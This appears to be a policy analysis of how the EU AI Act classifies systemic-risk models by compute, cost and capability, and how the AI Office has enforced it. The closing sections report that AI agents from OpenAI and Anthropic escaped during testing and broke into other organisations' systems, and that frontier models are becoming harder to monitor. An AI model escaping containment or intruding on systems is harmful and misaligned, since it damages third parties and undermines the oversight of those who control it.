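All three models end up with heavier duties, but for different reasons. DeepSeek-V3 qualifies on capability despite its low compute. Llama 3.1 405B is the hardest case. Its lower score is too weak a reason to overturn a presumption when the weights will be public, because the gap of 0.47 is within the margin of error and the two models can't be separated on Epoch AI's index either. If Meta had instead offered the model only to a few business customers, the model would have been exempt from the duties with the same test result.

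The results also depend on the reference model. If o1-preview replaced GPT-4o as the reference, at most one of the three models, DeepSeek-V3, could still reach the required level. The case for GPT-4o would then depend mostly on how many people use it.

### Requiring any indicator or all of them

A simpler rule would set a threshold for each indicator and count how many a model passes. The table compares four such rules. The first two columns of results use the three real models, with thresholds of 10^25 FLOP, $50 million for the final training run and GPT-4o's index score. In these columns, a model counts as deserving heavier duties if it scores at least as high as GPT-4o.

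The last two columns use an invented group of 100 models, ten of which warrant heavier duties. Each of three indicators flags 80% of those ten and 10% of the other 90, and the indicators' errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Real models missed | Real models included needlessly | Invented models missed | Invented models included needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone (compute, for the real models) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
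| Any of the three | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 24 |
| At least two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

An "any" rule misses a systemically important model only if all three indicators fail to flag it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. An "all" rule flags one only if all three indicators do, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so it misses almost half of these models.

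Requiring two indicators looks like the best compromise for the invented models but does no better than compute alone for the real ones, because compute and cost are nearly the same indicator. Llama used enough compute to pass both, while DeepSeek-V3 used too little to pass either. A regulator that counts indicators should count these two as one. The real-model results also make the "any" rule look better than it is, since the index score is both an indicator and the standard for judging the rules.

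Which error is worse depends on how much it costs to include a model. Running six benchmarks on 24 harmless models, at about $1,000 per run, would cost about $144,000 plus staff time. Making all their developers meet the full duties, at $1 million each, would cost $24 million. An "any" rule is therefore suitable for deciding which models to examine, but a bad way to decide which developers must meet the full duties.

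Existing laws combine the indicators differently. California's SB 53 requires both high compute and high revenue for its heavier duties, while the EU lets a model qualify through either compute or designation. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for its safety duties, ten times the EU's. Its enforcement decree adds criteria for how advanced the technology is and how much risk it poses, and a model must meet these as well as the compute threshold.

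### Where to set the compute threshold

In 2025, Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They thought the lower threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that the regulator could examine each one thoroughly.

Two forecasts from the same year support their concern about numbers. Kumar and Manning give 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI gives ranges from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one.

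| Forecast | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Already public in April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning first project the world's total AI computing, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Most of it goes to the largest models, since models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute in 2023.

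These are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. That number could be lower, because some models will be available only in China and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose, or higher, because companies that modify a model heavily can become providers too. Erben and colleagues' projections for August 2025 to August 2026 are also very uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

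Even a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not keep the number of models above it at 10 to 20 for long. Epoch AI's median forecast is that about 30 models will exceed it by the start of 2027, so the EU would soon have to raise the threshold again.

Developments since then have made raising the threshold look riskier. Erben and colleagues assumed that training compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving, though they called the measurements very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' later estimate of sixfold efficiency gains a year suggests the opposite. Going by Kaplan's disclosure, a 10^26 threshold would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and South Korea's threshold probably does miss them. The forecasts may also prove too high, because they assume that the largest training runs will keep growing at roughly their historical rate.

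The EU should therefore keep 10^25 FLOP for the presumption and add a lower threshold for testing. It would still need to manage the workload. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. An increase from 30 models in April 2025 to 165 by the end of 2028 means about 37 new ones a year. If a thorough evaluation takes four people three months, evaluating them all would occupy the whole unit. Promptly releasing outdated models from oversight and saving full evaluations for unclear or dangerous cases would reduce the work without missing efficient new models.

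### Fixed, relative and reviewed thresholds

A fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP is easy to plan for, but it goes out of date. Each year, more models also cross it than the year before.

A relative threshold moves with the largest training run so far. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to capture 14 to 16 models a year (with a 90% range of 6 to 35), which is close to the number Erben and colleagues want.

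However, one company's very large training run could then exempt everyone else. If a developer trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it, even if that model was no better. Developers would also depend on a competitor's figures, as they would with a relative spending threshold. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could choose what to disclose to move the threshold.

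A reviewed threshold stays fixed until the regulator changes it. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year, covering how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved and how fast efficiency is rising. Elsewhere in the study, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert staff, because breakthroughs can happen between scheduled reviews. The two ideas are compatible if the staff can call an extra review.

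Developers need advance notice of threshold changes because a training run usually takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator publish a non-binding range for future thresholds. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to keep tracking the largest models for six months has to allow for compute to about double in that time.

The Commission could review the threshold twice a year, but EU procedure would make it difficult to change it that often. After the Commission adopts a delegated act to change it, Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can designate a single model much faster, so designation is the better tool for unexpected cases.

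### Rebuttal and designation

A provider that wants to rebut the presumption has to submit its argument with its notification, often before there is a model to test.

Erben and colleagues mention that a provider could make such early arguments more convincing by using early experiments to predict the finished model's test results. The regulator would later compare these predictions with the actual scores. Suppose a provider predicts that its model will score 0.9 below the reference model. If it does, the regulator has good reason to accept the rebuttal. If it matches the reference model, the regulator should reject the rebuttal and trust the provider's next prediction less. Meta could not have won such a case for Llama 3.1 405B with an accurate prediction, because the real gap between it and the reference model was too small.

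Designation lets the Commission include models below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3. Erben and colleagues therefore think the threshold doesn't have to be perfect. But the Commission has to notice such a model first, and developers have no duty to notify it of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The scientific panel's alerts help only if the panel has test results to work from, which testing at the lower threshold would provide. By early December 2026, there was no sign that the Commission had publicly designated any model this way.

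### Gaming and missing public figures

The rule for combining indicators affects how a developer can avoid the duties. Under an "all" rule, it only has to get below one threshold, so it will choose the easiest. It might replace machine-generated training data with human-written text to save compute, or move some spending to a partner. Under an "any" rule, it has to get below every threshold. Training with less compute may make the model weaker, and if the developer hides the model's strength in tests, the scores it sends the regulator will contradict its advertising.

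Developers can exploit a stepwise procedure. A developer can plan a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP to stay below the filter's threshold, release the model and then keep training it. The filter should therefore count all training compute, including any used after release. A developer could also time a release to come just before a threshold changes. Applying the new threshold to later versions of the model would limit the benefit of doing so.

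Outsiders can check little of this information. Epoch AI had training compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, and some of those are estimates. OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's compute, so the three-model comparison relies partly on an outsider's guess. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify both compute figures and test results.

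The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Customers could use a bare list to see which models have heavier duties, but not to check whether the Commission classified them correctly. If the Commission also published each model's training compute to the nearest power of ten, its test scores and a short reason for its classification, researchers could find many errors without the Commission revealing how a company trains its models.

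### Objections to the approach

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A hospital's diagnostic tool and a video game can use the same model, but only the hospital's use endangers patients. That difference is a good reason for strict rules on medical software, but regulating only uses leaves some problems to people who can't solve them. A hospital can test the tool's diagnoses, but only the developer can do much to remove bias from the training data, prevent theft of the model's weights or find out whether the model can attack power grids.

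A related objection is that a compute threshold is not technology-neutral, meaning that it treats equally risky products differently because of how companies made them. This is true of a threshold based on compute alone, which favours companies that rely on distillation or on long answers. The EU's category is more neutral because it depends on capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption. But the category is not neutral in practice if the Commission never designates efficient models and rarely accepts rebuttals.

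Companies also complain about cost and delay. The full duties can be a serious expense for a small developer, but the test costs thousands of dollars, and most models would need nothing more. The complaint about delay is fairer, especially from a developer whose rivals release new models every few weeks. At three working days per benchmark, one person could run six benchmarks in less than four weeks, and several people could finish in days. A regulator could also set a deadline for its own decision and let the release go ahead if it misses that deadline, except where tests have found dangerous abilities or the developer plans to publish the weights.

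### How the AI Office has used its powers

Under the enforcement powers it gained on 2 August 2026, the Commission can also fine companies for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its questions and for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, in German). Before ordering a change, it normally holds a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

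The Commission began by asking developers for information. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a French report from late August, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests about safety and security. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. It skipped some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

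Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the EU requested information from dozens of companies. Most of these requests seem to have concerned copyright, since Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright alone. A company that ignores a first request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

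Testing models before release has gone less well than requesting documents, which is the easy part of the procedure. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay in access to Anthropic's model at three months. A test that late can still lead to restrictions, but it can't inform a decision before release.

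The Commission took a harder tone after AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These channels could supply much of the evidence for a review after release.

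In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the break-ins. According to Uuk's summary, it asked about the number of incidents, the effects in the EU, any changes to the companies' safety practices, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

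The Act may not cover the incidents, because both companies' agents escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported these doubts in October. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts agree, developers will have to assess risks well before release, when compute and cost are often the only figures available.

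The AI Office has therefore mostly used its power to ask questions, and mostly about providers and models that nobody doubts are important. Its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic give little indication of how it would handle a disputed case, such as an efficient model below the threshold or a large one whose developer says it is harmless.
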